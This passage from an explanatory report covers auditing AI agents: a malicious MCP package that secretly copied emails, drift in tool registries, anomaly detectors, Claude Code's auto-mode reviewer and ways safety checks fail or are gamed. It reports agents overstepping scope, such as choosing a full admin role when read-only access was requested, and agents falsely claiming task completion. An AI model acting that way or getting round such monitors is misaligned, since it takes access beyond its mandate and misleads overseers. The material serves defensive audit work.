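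ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the package's first upload to 15 September. If that is right, the package was harmless for only about two days, which left little time for developers to come to trust it in their daily work, as Koi says they had. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is also uncertain, because Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day.

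Comparing permissions would not have revealed the change, because the tool already had permission to send email. If Koi is right that nothing else changed, comparing tool definitions would not have revealed it either. Checking the version number would have raised an alert, but it would also have raised alerts for the harmless releases. Comparing the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have revealed the change, because a single new line added the extra recipient. A company that installed only reviewed versions would have kept 1.0.15 until someone had reviewed the new line.

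A company that first installed version 1.0.16 had no clean version in its baseline. It could have compared the package with Postmark's public code, or compared the recipients in each tool call with those in the mail service's delivery log. The log would have contained one address that the agent never supplied. In the purchasing example, a filter on the mail server would block the blind copy, which a filter that reads only the agent's tool calls would miss.

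Impersonation has continued since then. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package that imitated the official MCP server for Postgres and sent out information about the user's computer during installation. Comparing versions after adoption comes too late to stop such a package, so the first approval should include a check of who published it.

### How often tools and permissions change

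The best figures come from public lists of MCP servers, not from companies' own agents. Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and their 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address. In 40.6%, the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to another host under the same name are the most concerning for an auditor. Many of these moves may be ordinary changes of hosting company, and Kraishan did not test whether any server had become malicious.

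Bharti followed the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 snapshots that covered 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the records had changed and 3.3% had a new description. About 1.47% of the servers changed on a typical day, but the same servers changed repeatedly. Among servers with enough observations, three quarters never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. If each change had affected a random server, about 36% of servers would have changed after 30 days (1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30), three times the measured figure.

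Bharti found that re-auditing only the 5% of servers with the most earlier changes would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. It would also miss new servers, which have no history. Bharti recommends checking a description again whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the full registry. This would be little work for an agent's owner, because at the daily rate above, 20 typical servers would produce about two changed records a week, probably most of them from one or two servers.

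Neither study could measure how the tools themselves changed between versions, because the registry does not store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared tools across successive releases of servers on npm and observations of servers hosted on Smithery, another MCP registry. It found that 32.5% of the initial tools had changed by the latest version and that developers had withdrawn another 22.1%. These figures are higher than Bharti's partly because they measure changes to tools, and developers can revise several of a server's tools without editing its registry description.

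Excess permissions are harder to measure than changes. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for several weaknesses, including access broader than a tool needs, then checked 42 of the broad-access warnings by hand. Only 10 were correct, so searching code for suspicious patterns is a poor substitute for listing what an agent's account may do. None of these studies compared the approved, granted and used permissions of working agents, so they cannot show how often a company's agents have more access than anyone approved.

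#### The rise from 27% to 65%

The share of "action" tools that agents use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, who cite the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money, while other tools only read or analyse information.

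Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and had a language model classify them as action, reasoning or perception tools. Human experts agreed with the classification in 81% of the cases they checked. The two percentages are shares of downloads, not of tool calls. Stein had download counts for 3,854 of the servers and assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. An agent that installs a server with nine action tools and one reading tool therefore counts as 90% action, even if it only uses the reading tool.

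Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than routine production work. Only 36% of published tools were action tools, so their high share of downloads comes from a smaller number of popular servers, especially those that control a browser or a whole computer. The study supports the claim that developers increasingly download tools that can act, but it did not track changes to individual servers and does not show that any existing agent gained permissions.

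Its count of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, so a payment tool like the one in the example is now easy to find and install. In its data, general-purpose tools also grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Permission to use a general-purpose tool such as a browser is a single line in the baseline, but it may let the agent do whatever its logged-in accounts allow on every website it can reach. For such a tool, the approved entry should list the permitted sites and accounts.

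### Temporary grants, emergency access and late approvals

Some legitimate expansions look wrong because the three lists describe different moments. If someone withdraws access on Sunday, an auditor who compares Saturday's use with Monday's grants will find a used permission with no matching grant. The comparison should use the permissions in force at the time of each action, which the company can reconstruct from the access system's change log.

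The log is also necessary for finding short grants. If a program copies the list of permissions once a day, a two-hour grant made at a random time has about an 8% chance (2 in 24) of appearing in the copy. Someone trying to hide a brief grant from the daily copies would usually succeed.

An approval for temporary access should state when the access starts and ends. Suppose an employee approves the purchasing agent's access to an archive of old supplier contracts for 1 to 14 October. The check should accept the grant during those two weeks and raise an alert if it still exists on 15 October. An open connection may continue after the grant ends. According to its documentation, the official Python library for Model Context Protocol does not re-check a caller's access for each notice on an open stream, so developers should end the connection when the caller's access lapses.

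Emergency access needs a rule that allows approval afterwards, within a deadline. Suppose the price list fails on a Saturday, and an engineer lets the agent write to it for three hours to restore the missing prices. Company policy requires a manager to approve such access by the end of the next working day. The check should raise an alert on Saturday, mark it as awaiting approval, and escalate it if no manager has approved the access by Monday evening. It should also confirm that the write permission was removed after three hours and that the agent used it only on the price list.

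For late approvals, the system should store both when the decision was made and when it was entered, so that the auditor can tell a late record from a late decision. If a manager approved a permission only on Monday, the agent's use of it on Saturday was unapproved unless the emergency rule applied. If a form filled in on Monday gives Friday as the decision date, the auditor should look for evidence that already existed on Friday, such as a signed message or an entry in the approval system, because anyone filling in the form could have backdated it.

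Waiting a day before raising alerts would remove many of these false alarms. That may be acceptable for read access to a price list, but it is a bad rule for payments, because the agent could spend the €2,000 before anyone saw the alert.

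## How is unusual tool use told from ordinary use?

Here, tool use is unusual when the agent's permissions allow it but its task does not explain it. Comparing approved and granted permissions cannot reveal such use, since every call is on the approved list. An automated check can instead compare the calls with written rules, the agent's past work, or the request the agent was carrying out. Any of these comparisons can raise an alert, but an auditor usually needs evidence from outside the trace to decide whether the use was legitimate.

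Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing agent to find the cheapest printer paper. The agent reads all 4,000 records in the supplier register, 100 at a time, and emails them as a file to an address inside the company. It has permission to read the register and to send internal email, but three kinds of detector could still raise an alert.

| Detector | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
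|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate rules | Exact limits, and the arguments of each call | Any call beyond a stated limit, even on the first day | Misuse within the limits, or of a kind nobody foresaw |
| Statistical baseline | A history of ordinary work | Unusual amounts, orders and combinations | Harmful behaviour that is common, and small changes to arguments |
| Language model as reviewer | The user's request and a readable trace | Calls that do not serve the request | Cases where it misjudges what the user authorised |

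### Rules drawn from the mandate

An agent's mandate is the work that someone has authorised it to do. Permissions set the outer limit of what the agent can reach, and mandate rules state how it may use that access for its work. The company could write rules like these:

| Aspect | Rule for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Read only suppliers that sell the requested product |
| Destination | Send mail only to the buyer who made the request |
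| Amount | Read at most 200 supplier records per task |
| Time | Start tasks only between 07:00 and 19:00 on working days |
| Order | Read current prices before writing a recommendation |

The export breaks the rules on arguments and amount, and also the rule on destination if the address is not the buyer's.

To enforce a rule about the order of tool calls, the program must remember earlier calls. In the policy language of *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. Before each call, the program checks whether the calls already made, followed by the new one, could begin a permitted sequence. A policy can also carry a value from one step to another, for example to require that the mail goes to the buyer who made the request.

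Companies usually have such policies only as ordinary text. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies, such as a rule to pay only known counterparties, into checks that take microseconds and do not call a language model. The checks rely on facts from tool results and user messages, never on the agent's own claims, so an agent cannot pass by writing that the buyer has approved the export. However, the checks enforce even a badly translated rule exactly as written, so someone should test them on real traces before using them.

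### Statistical baselines

A statistical baseline uses earlier traces to summarise the agent's ordinary work. The simplest baseline measures volume. If the purchasing agent has never read more than 85 supplier records in one task, reading 4,000 raises an alert, and no one has to write a rule about suppliers. Another check flags combinations of actions that the agent has never used before, such as a bulk read and an email attachment in the same task. Almost every combination is new for a new agent, so the company needs some weeks of history before these alerts are useful.

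A finer check is to examine the transitions from one step to the next. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that groups similar steps into clusters, so that an analyst can treat each run as a path through a limited set of states. For the purchasing agent, the states can be the four tools plus the end of the task.

The surprise of a transition is −log₂(p), where p is its probability in the baseline. An ordinary transition with probability 0.6 scores 0.7 bits, and one with probability 0.001 scores 10 bits. Each additional bit means the transition is half as likely.

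Counting gives the probabilities, but a transition that never occurred would get a probability of zero and an infinite surprise. A single new step would then outweigh everything else in the trace. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small number α to every count:

p = (c + α) / (n + αk)

Here c is how often the transition occurred, n is the number of times the agent left the first state, and k is the number of possible next steps. With α = 1, which statisticians call Laplace smoothing, 1,000 observed steps after "read suppliers" might give these values:

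| Next step | Count | Smoothed probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prices | 600 | 0.598 | 0.7 bits |
| Read suppliers again | 250 | 0.250 | 2.0 bits |
| Write a recommendation | 130 | 0.130 | 2.9 bits |
| End the task | 20 | 0.021 | 5.6 bits |
| Send mail | 0 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

The score of an unseen step depends partly on the choice of α. With α = 0.1, sending mail would score 13.3 bits. The score also depends on the amount of history. After only ten observations, an unseen step scores 3.9 bits with α = 1, which is reasonable because ten observations are weak evidence of what is rare.

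During the export, the agent calls "read suppliers" 40 times in a row. Each repeated call scores only 2 bits, so none looks unusual on its own. The first high score comes when the agent sends the mail. If the agent looks up a price between the last read and the mail, that score may be low too, because mail after a price lookup may be common. The volume check would still catch the export.

A baseline with a longer memory could connect the mail with the earlier reading, but it needs more data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models agent traces in this way, compares one step of memory with two using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each number estimated from the data. For the purchasing agent, one step of memory requires 16 free probabilities (four for each tool) and two steps require 64. The criterion favours the longer memory only if it raises the log-likelihood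 (the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded traces) by more than 48, the number of extra probabilities.

A step's rarity does not establish whether it is harmful. *SafetyDrift* (2026) used 285 labelled agent traces to estimate how often agents move between five levels of risk. From the level "mild", agents moved directly to a violation 13% of the time. That transition scores 2.9 bits, the same score that the table above gives for writing a recommendation.

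Checking only tool names can also miss attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained programs to tell attacked sessions from ordinary ones, using 605 ordinary and 3,797 attacked sessions from a public benchmark. With tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments, the AUC was 0.64, not much better than guessing. With the text of the arguments and responses, the same type of program reached 0.917, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975. But the program that scored 0.917 caught only 37% of the 57 sessions in which an attacker had changed nothing but the arguments. The export is a similar case if the register tool can return all 4,000 records in one call, because it then differs from an ordinary lookup by a single argument.

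Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, combined the order of calls with their content by learning rules from an agent's history:

1. The system collects tool calls, with their inputs and outputs, from a gateway log.
2. It assigns each tool to a level according to its usual place in the work, and splits each run into short units that follow these levels.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred. In a clinic, for example, knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopaedics.
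4. For a new run, the system first checks whether the order is known, then whether the conditions hold.

The learned order can expose an attack that contains no suspicious text. In an internal exercise at a technology company, attackers got an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities to write its report before verifying the results. The system detected 132 of 140 planted disturbances of this general kind.

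### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the buyer's request alongside the trace and judge whether the calls served the request. For example, it might flag a call that reads crane suppliers' records when the request was to find cheap paper, even if no rule mentions cranes. *TrajAD* (2026) argues for reviewing the whole run because some faults, such as redundant actions, look plausible when each call is checked alone.

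The reviewer's instructions affect what it flags. Under the prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), the reviewer judges separately whether the agent stayed within what the user authorised and whether it did something unsafe, even if the user asked for it. The reviewer is also told not to flag harmless read-only operations merely because harm is conceivable. This should reduce false alarms, but the purchasing agent's 40 reads are read-only too, so the reviewer might not flag anything until the agent sends the file.

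A reviewer can also appear to detect faults that it cannot see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a language model only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the model's input was identical with and without the fault. The model still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, the same rate at which it flagged the correct originals. Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the original runs from the rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero for these four types. An auditor choosing a reviewer should ask for the same comparison.

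Cost is the other limitation. In Dar's comparison, sorting steps by text patterns costs nothing per step, clustering costs little, and using a generative language model costs the most. If the company changes its categories, the language model must reread everything. A common compromise is to use cheap rules to choose which actions the model reviews.

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested this compromise in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. Some of their rules apply to a single action, and others to a sequence, such as access to sensitive data followed by an outgoing transfer. A language model then reviews each action the rules select, together with recent steps and the task, before the agent can carry it out.

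### Results on agent traces

Two studies compared a language model alone with a combined method. Liu and colleagues used 1,300 ordinary and 300 abnormal traces from a simulated procurement agent at a car manufacturer. Zhang and colleagues replayed 149 runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe, from the public benchmark OpenAgentSafety. Recall is the share of bad runs that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged runs that were bad.

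| Test | Detector | Recall | Precision | False alarms among good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Language model alone (GPT-OSS-120B) | 49% | 96% | About 2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Learned rules with the same model | 93% | 94% | About 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language model reviews every action | 81.5% | 89% | 11.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rules select actions for review | 72.8% | 94% | 5.9% |

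The false-alarm rates for the procurement agent and the precision for the workplace tasks can be calculated from the other published figures. About half of the runs in each test were bad, so precision would be far lower in a company where nearly all runs are ordinary.

The learned rules helped most with weaker reviewers. With DeepSeek-V3, recall on procurement rose from 76% to 93%, a smaller gain than with GPT-OSS-120B. The traces came from an agent with a fixed workflow, in which each request passes through a category and a budget level before submission. An agent that plans its own work would leave a less regular history from which to learn rules.

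In the workplace test, selecting actions by rule reduced average token use from 47,800 to 14,600 per run. At 1,000 runs a day, this would save about 33 million tokens daily. But reviewing only the selected actions missed ten unsafe runs that the full review had caught. In five of them, the rules never selected the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks for which the benchmark had recorded only a number, not the text on the button, so no rule could have identified them.

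The recall of 72.8% is also partly a result of how Zhang and colleagues scored the traces. The provider's safety filter blocked some traces, and the researchers counted each of these as a detection. Fourteen of the 59 detections were counted only because the filter had blocked the trace, and without them recall could be as low as 55.6%. The researchers also kept only runs on which two sets of labels agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

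A simpler program can sometimes outperform a language model at reviewing agent runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that falsely claim to have completed a task. When each detector could flag 10% of the runs, a lightweight program based on word frequencies found 72% of the false claims, and the best language-model reviewer found 13%. Half of the program's alerts were still wrong, so the paper recommends using it to choose which runs people should read, not to act without them. The result may not carry over to unauthorised tool use, which may lack the typical wording that false claims of success often have.

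### Anthropic's checks on its own agents

Benchmarks contain constructed faults, so results from ordinary work are valuable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, including its use by Anthropic's own staff. In auto mode, a language model approves or blocks actions instead of asking the user each time. Auto mode was designed to block actions rather than to produce audit evidence, but both tasks require judging whether the user's request explains the action.

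Some harmless actions, such as reading files, skip the check. For the rest, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, with a bias towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first flags. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead to a wrong decision.

The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, while the full check wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But the full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they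 exclude anything that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but did not check whether the user's apparent approval covered the particular action. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives three further examples from inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The check blocked both actions. The company has since added information about the destination, because sending code to a team's private repository can be routine, while sending the same code to a public one is a leak.

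The same article compares the check with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own code, and may have cared less about the consequences.

Anthropic evaluated its own product, and an outside test produced much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 253 actions in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. The test varied how specific the requests were and how much damage an action could do. Some dangerous actions never reached the reviewer, which missed 70.3% of those that did. This account is second-hand, and another language model assigned the labels, with some human verification. The difference from Anthropic's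 17% still suggests that vague requests are much harder to judge than the cases Anthropic collected.

### The same export as a quarterly task

Now suppose the finance department checks every supplier's address and bank details four times a year. On 1 October, a finance manager asks the purchasing agent for the full register. The agent reads 4,000 records in 40 calls and mails the file to the manager, exactly as in the paper example.

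The volume baseline and the rules on arguments and amount raise the same alerts as before. The previous review was about three months earlier, so a baseline built from the last 60 days cannot contain it. A baseline built from at least 100 days would include one earlier export of the same size. The language model is most likely to tell the two exports apart, because the request now mentions all suppliers. But it can only compare the trace with the request's wording, and cannot determine whether the manager was entitled to make the request.

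The auditor can settle the question with records that the agent did not write:

- a task in the finance system, created before the export, that asks for every supplier
- the manager's role, and a policy that lets this role request the register
- the mail server's record that the file went only to the manager
- the trace and request from the previous quarter.

The previous quarter's request shows that the task is familiar, but it does not authorise the agent to do the task now. A document the agent read during the task is also poor evidence of authorisation, since anyone who can edit the document could have put the request there.

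Even if the export serves a real business need, it falls outside the purchasing agent's approved instructions, which cover comparing offers and recommending purchases, not reviewing supplier details for finance. The company should approve the quarterly review as a separate task, with its own dates, record limit and recipient. Raising the general limit to 4,000 records instead would also suppress the alert in the printer paper case.

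### Faulty baselines and changing work

A baseline learned from faulty behaviour makes the fault look normal. If the agent had mailed supplier data straight after reading it in 50 of the 1,000 recorded steps, that transition would score only 4.3 bits, less than ending the task does in the table above.

One bad run can distort a volume threshold. Suppose 99 tasks read 10 records each and one reads 4,000. The mean is then about 50 and the standard deviation about 397, so a limit of three standard deviations above the mean would allow a task to read 1,241 records. The median is still 10, so it is a safer starting point for a limit. In Liu and colleagues' system, new data can add relations between tools but never remove them, so a harmful order of tool calls that enters the history stays acceptable until someone rebuilds the rules from clean traces.

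The company should review the traces before learning from them, at least those with the largest amounts and the rarest steps. Mandate rules are a useful cross-check because their limits come from the authorised work rather than the agent's past behaviour.

Legitimate work also changes, as when a new product line brings new suppliers or a new model version calls the same tools in a different order. In Zavrak's tests, the programs given no argument text had an AUC of 0.90 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, but only 0.64 on new tasks, because they had partly learned to recognise the tasks rather than the attacks. Dar warns that old categories can similarly misrepresent new behaviour.

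If the company updates the baseline continuously, it gets fewer false alarms but can miss gradual growth. Suppose the agent reads 5% more records every week. Each week's total is only about 13% above the average of the previous four, so an alarm set at 50% above that average would never sound, although the weekly total would grow nearly thirteenfold in a year. As with model changes, the remedy is to compare new work with a fixed baseline from the day of approval as well as with recent weeks. After an approved change of model or instructions, the company can start a new baseline and rely more on rules until it has enough history.

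### Work spread over several agents or accounts

Twenty agents that each read 200 supplier records can together copy the entire register without any of them exceeding the limit for a single task. Each agent's volume may also look ordinary if its baseline includes a few large tasks. To detect this, the check has to total the records across all accounts, both by original request and by final recipient.

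The steps can also be divided between agents by type, with one agent reading the register and another sending the mail. Neither agent's trace alone contains the suspicious combination. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, whose rules can follow an event's origin back through earlier events, including events in other agents. Such a rule could stop any agent from mailing register data, provided the traces record where the data came from.

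Delegation also makes it harder to judge authorisation. Anthropic points out that when one agent delegates to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so everything it does seems authorised. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still visible. It also checks the second agent's actions before the results go back, in case something that agent read has misled it.

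Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two simulated systems with several agents. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to get another agent to destroy a data store under the pretext of maintenance. The method flagged all ten attacks in each system, raised no false alarms in ten ordinary runs of each, and used over 80% fewer tokens than a review of every action. However, ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%. The ordinary runs also contained few sensitive operations, and in the second system the rules selected no ordinary actions for review. A legitimate bulk export, like the quarterly supplier review, would have been a harder test.

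## What do failed safety checks and repeated human overrides show?

A failed safety check can mean that the agent did something forbidden, or that the check broke or never started. Repeated overrides mean that people are rejecting the agent's work more often than before, but the reviewers may be wrong. An unusually low number of either deserves as much attention as a high one, because the checks may have stopped blocking anything or the reviewers may be too tired to reject bad work.

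### Three events that reports often count together

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to send 1,000 emails in a week. A filter should examine each one and block any that is going to an outside address. The company's records show these results:

| Result | Emails |
|---|---|
| The filter ran and allowed the email | 962 |
| The filter ran and blocked the email | 8 |
| The filter crashed or timed out | 20 |
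| The filter never ran | 10 |

If the filter's decisions are correct, the number of forbidden emails is between 8 and 38, and the company can't narrow it down without examining the 30 unchecked emails. It should therefore report the eight forbidden emails and the 30 unchecked ones separately, along with the share of required checks that finished, which is 97% here. Reporting only the total of "38 failed checks" would suggest that the agent tried to write to outsiders 38 times, and reporting only the eight would suggest that the other 992 emails were fine.

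Each event also needs a different response. After a block, the auditor looks at what the agent was doing. A crash or timeout goes first to the engineers who run the filter. If the filter never ran, someone may have switched it off, or the agent may have a way around it, so the auditor should look for an unapproved change. A filter that never ran leaves no record, so to find these cases the company has to start from the mail server's list of messages, as it does when looking for missing traces.

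The unchecked emails may differ from the checked ones. Large attachments take longer to scan, for example, so timeouts may be most common among the emails that carry the most data.

### When a check is unavailable

A system fails closed if it stops an action that it cannot check, and fails open if it lets the action through. Failing closed is the better rule for payments and outgoing mail because they are hard to undo. When the agent is reading the price list, the company may prefer to let it continue, record that the check did not run, and run the check later. The approved baseline should state the rule for each check, since changing "stop" to "continue" loosens the check even if the filter stays the same.

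The system can retry a check after a crash or timeout, but should not retry after a block. Suppose a language model reviews each email and blocks a forbidden one 90% of the time. If the system runs the check up to three times and accepts the first approval, a forbidden email has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting through, assuming the three answers are independent.

Another option is to hand the decision to a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode, the automated approval described earlier, goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. With this approach, however, a long outage could send a buyer hundreds of emails to approve, and people are bad at this kind of work.

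### Checks that stop working unnoticed

Hospitals have years of experience with automated checks that fail silently. Many use clinical decision support, software that shows doctors and nurses warnings and reminders while they work. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults in such a system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

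One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them but not for new patients. It appeared less and less often as the earlier patients stopped taking the drug. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration.

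To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a linear model to the number of alerts on normal days, allowing for the trend over time and for weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but only 23,519 appeared, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients affected was probably smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

After this discovery, the team plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found a worse case. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had been faulty for 850 days, with an estimated 176,708 missed alerts. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition had a value to match, so both were always false and the rule could never produce a reminder. It could still run for every child without an error, so counting crashes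 and skipped checks would not have revealed the fault.

Staff quickly reported faults that caused extra alerts, but rarely noticed missing ones. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 senior medical informatics officers at other organisations. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports and only nine from ongoing system testing. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the result suggests that complaints are a poor way to detect a check that has stopped producing alerts.

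### Inserting known test cases

A company can find a silent failure by regularly giving the check a case with a known answer. For the mail filter, this could work as follows:

1. Every hour, a program submits one email to an outside test address and one to a company address, using the agent's normal route.
2. The filter should block the first and allow the second. Without the second, a filter that blocks everything would pass the test.
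3. The program marks both as tests in a separate record, so that they do not inflate the count of real blocks, and makes sure that the company owns the outside address.
4. If either result is wrong, the company raises an alert and re-examines every email since the last successful test.

The test has to use the production system. Wright and colleagues recommend testing rules in the live environment after any related change, including rules that nobody meant to edit. They suspect that an engineer changed the lead reminder by mistake while trying to edit a different rule. If so, testing only the rule the engineer meant to edit would not have caught the fault.

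Old test cases can also hide a fault. A permanent test patient created before November 2009 would have kept amiodarone's old code, so the thyroid alert would have passed every test while failing for new patients. The program should create at least some test cases from scratch, the way real cases enter the system.

A complete breakdown shows up at the next test, but a check that misses one case in fifty could pass many tests before anyone noticed. If a check misses a share p of cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent test cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

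p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

According to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems, a safety check that completes 29 tests without a miss probably has a miss rate below 10%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes 299 tests without a miss, and showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes 2,995. Sending the same email 299 times does not count as 299 tests, because a filter that recognises one wording may miss another.

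### Why the number of blocks rises

If the filter used to block 20 emails a week and now blocks 50, there are at least three possible explanations, which can't be distinguished from the weekly total alone. Attackers may be sending the agent more malicious requests, someone may have made the filter stricter, or the agent may be behaving worse after a change of model or instructions.

Two fixed test sets can help tell them apart. One consists of stored emails that go directly to the filter. The other consists of purchasing tasks that go to the agent in a test environment, where a program counts the agent's attempts to write to outsiders before the filter acts on them.

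| Explanation | Stored emails sent to the filter | Fixed tasks given to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks, or different work | Same number blocked | Same number of forbidden attempts |
| Stricter filter | More blocked | Same number of forbidden attempts |
| Worse model or instructions | Same number blocked | More forbidden attempts |

Suppose the filter blocks 40 of 200 stored emails, just as it did last month, but the agent's forbidden attempts rise from 4 to 18 in 200 tasks. That increase of 7 percentage points is about three standard errors, so the agent has probably changed. If neither result had changed, the auditor would read a sample of the blocked emails to see how the daily work had changed. More than one explanation can be true, particularly if the company updated the model and the filter in the same week.

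A software upgrade at the Boston hospital caused the system to produce 1.24 million alerts in a few days, compared with about 381,000 expected, and to suggest mammograms for a two-month-old boy. The patients had not changed, so running the same stored patient records through the system before and after the upgrade would have shown that the upgrade was the cause.

A test set loses its value if engineers adjust the filter until it passes. When Anthropic hardened auto mode's reviewer, an outside company, Apollo Research, tested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An auditor should compare results case by case, because the total can improve even when the new version misses attacks that the old one caught.

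The number of blocked actions also does not show that a check works well. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action, and calls this evidence that the check is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks. But many of those blocks could be false alarms. To judge how well the check works, someone would have to examine samples of both the blocked and the allowed actions.

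### What to count as an override

The override rate is the number of recommendations that people rejected, reversed or replaced, divided by the number they reviewed. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 2,000 recommendations in a month. Buyers review 500 and override 35, so the override rate is 7%. The system accepts the other 1,500 automatically because they are small orders. Dividing by all 2,000 would give 1.75%, and this figure would fall further if the company accepted more orders automatically, even if reviewers disagreed just as often.

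It is difficult to know whether a person has really reviewed a case. A practical rule is to require an explicit decision on that case by someone who had opened the offers. This rules out bulk approvals, but it does not prove that the person read the offers.

Override rates also depend on the type of decision. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A combined rate would mostly reflect the share of plans among the cases. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission requests, so the 97% does not include the decisions users would have made there.

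People can also disagree without pressing a reject button. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, separates corrections, rejections, reports of failure and interruptions. In one example, a user asked for a change to a text file, but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. A company should decide beforehand which of these responses count as overrides, and whether fixing a typo in a recommendation counts too.

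### A control chart for overrides

A control chart plots a rate over time, with limits that show how far it would normally vary by chance. If buyers usually override 4% of the recommendations they review, the standard error for 500 reviewed cases is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

Thirty-five overrides in 500 reviews is 7%, which is 3 percentage points, or about 3.4 standard errors, above the usual 4%. With limits at three standard errors, the chart raises an alert at 34 or more overrides, or at 6 or fewer. If the true rate were still 4%, a month with at least 35 overrides would occur about once in 850 months. The limits are wider when there are fewer reviews. With only 100 reviewed cases, a rate of 7% would be 1.5 standard errors above the usual rate and would not raise an alert.

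The calculation treats the 4% rate as exactly known and the decisions as independent. If the rate came from a single earlier month with 20 overrides in 500 cases, it is also subject to chance, and the difference shrinks to about 2.1 standard errors. The decisions are not independent if, for example, one supplier's wrong price causes 15 overrides. The company should therefore set the usual rate from several months of data and check whether the overrides share a cause.

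A worse model is only one possible reason for the rise in overrides. The price list may be out of date, a new buyer may be stricter, or the company may have changed its policy on suppliers. The cases may also be harder. Suppose buyers override 1% of recommendations for routine reorders and 10% of those for new suppliers. If new suppliers go from a third of cases to two thirds, the overall rate rises from 4% to 7%, even though the agent is as good as before at both tasks.

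*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. In April 2023, staff suddenly began to override many more warnings that a patient's isolation precautions did not fit the infection. Technical staff found no error or change in the alert's logic. But around that time, the hospitals had ended universal masking for COVID-19, which changed the work that the alert checked.

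### When nobody overrides anything

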